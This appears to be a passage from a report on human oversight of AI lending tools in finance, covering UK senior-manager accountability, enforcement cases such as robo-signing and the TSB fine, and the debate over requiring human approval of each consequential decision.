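TLT advises firms to document what the reviewer is expected to do, what information they get, when they can intervene, and how they record challenges and escalate cases. For tool A, the bank might write that the officer compares the income on the payslips with the income used in the score, can stop any refusal before the customer hears of it, and sends income disagreements above €500 a month to a senior officer. An auditor can check each of these against real files, which is impossible with a policy that promises only "human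 oversight".

### Personal accountability in the UK

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named people answerable for parts of a financial firm. Each senior manager needs the regulator's approval and has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise that manager personally if it proves that they did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in their position. Under the certification part of the regime, the firm itself checks that other staff in certain important jobs are fit to do them.

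The head of consumer lending would therefore need to show what they did about tool A's errors. According to HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026), some in the industry think it unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for AI systems they do not fully understand, but the FCA thinks it reasonable to expect a certain level of understanding. The FCA's position seems fair if managers do not have to be able to read the model's code. Managers should know what the bank uses the tool for, how often it is wrong and how many of its errors the officers catch.

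A manager who never asked for the detection rate would struggle to argue that they took reasonable steps. Measuring it can feel risky, because a report that officers catch only 40% of errors would be awkward evidence if the manager did nothing about it. A manager who responded by cutting workloads and repeating the test would have a good defence.

Mills found that the regime works well while people act as operators, collaborators or consultants, but comes under strain at the approver and observer stages. TLT explains that more opaque systems, and models whose performance drifts over time, could make it hard for the regulator to tell who was responsible for an outcome. The committee that approves tool B's credit memos is already at the approver stage. Having a person sign every loan does not remove the problem, because the signer may not know why the memo recommends lending.

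No firm in the FCA's discussions with industry wanted to change the accountability model, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*. Mills also defends the model, arguing that in a technological race a firm might treat fines as a cost of growing quickly, while a personally liable manager has a reason to object.

Firms lack a clear account of "reasonable steps". Freshfields report that in January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers. Mills made a similar recommendation in July. The October examples cover accountability, but Rundle's criticism suggests that at least some lawyers are still waiting for a usable standard.

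### Enforcement cases

Robo-signing is a well-known case of nominal review in finance, though it did not involve AI. In 2010, it emerged that employees of US mortgage companies had signed thousands of sworn statements for foreclosure cases without checking the facts. An employee of GMAC Mortgage testified to signing about 10,000 documents a month, or roughly one per minute of full-time work. In 2012, the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states over robo-signing and other abuses.

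The case shows how workload can serve as evidence. No one can verify a foreclosure file in a minute, so nobody had to prove what the employee was thinking. The same argument could apply to a bank whose officers decide hundreds of loan applications a day, though a sworn statement to a court is more serious than an internal approval.

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority has also penalised a senior manager for relying too much on a supplier. In April 2023, it fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over the bank's failed move to a new IT system in 2018, which locked many customers out of their accounts. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed its supplier properly and got enough assurance that the supplier was ready. A manager who accepted a vendor's claims about a credit score without testing them could face a similar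 accusation.

Neither case settles how much thought someone reviewing an AI tool's output must give to each decision. The Hamburg fine for unexplained credit card refusals does not settle this either, because the software made those decisions alone.

### Should a person approve every consequential decision?

The 2026 dispute over human-in-the-loop oversight is about where a firm should put its effort. Alexander reported in May that officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) put overall accountability first. EU legislators have gone further towards requiring a person in individual decisions, through the coming rule on money-laundering checks and Article 22 of the GDPR. EDRi defended the Article 22 prohibition this year.

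The best argument for putting accountability first is that managers can then choose the control that works. If a tool makes 20 errors in 1,000 loans, officers who catch 40% of them remove eight, and the bank has to pay for the same review again with the next 1,000 loans. If the bank instead spent the money on better data and halved the tool's error rate, it would avoid ten errors in this batch and more in later ones. A rule that required a person in every decision could force the bank to keep paying for the less effective control.

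The best argument for involving a person in each consequential decision is that the accountable manager never learns about some of the harm a tool causes. If tool A refuses 50 applicants who would have repaid, the bank's default figures do not get worse, and most of those applicants will not know that the tool made a mistake. An officer who has their payslips might notice the error before the refusal goes out.

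The two camps are closer in practice than the dispute suggests. The FSB's own guidance in October recommended clear triggers for human approval of AI agents' actions. Firms that use advanced AI for cyber security, where speed is a strong reason to automate, told the FCA that human oversight remains critical, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). Mills expects firms to automate routine tasks that are easy to reverse, and to keep stronger human controls over actions that involve a lot of money or matter greatly to a customer.

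They differ most over decisions that are small for the bank but important to the customer, such as refusing a €2,000 loan. The case for involving a person is stronger in these decisions, because the bank's own figures will not show that a refusal was wrong. But that case depends on the officer catching a reasonable share of wrongful refusals, so anyone who wants an officer involved in each decision should also want the bank to measure how many the officer catches.
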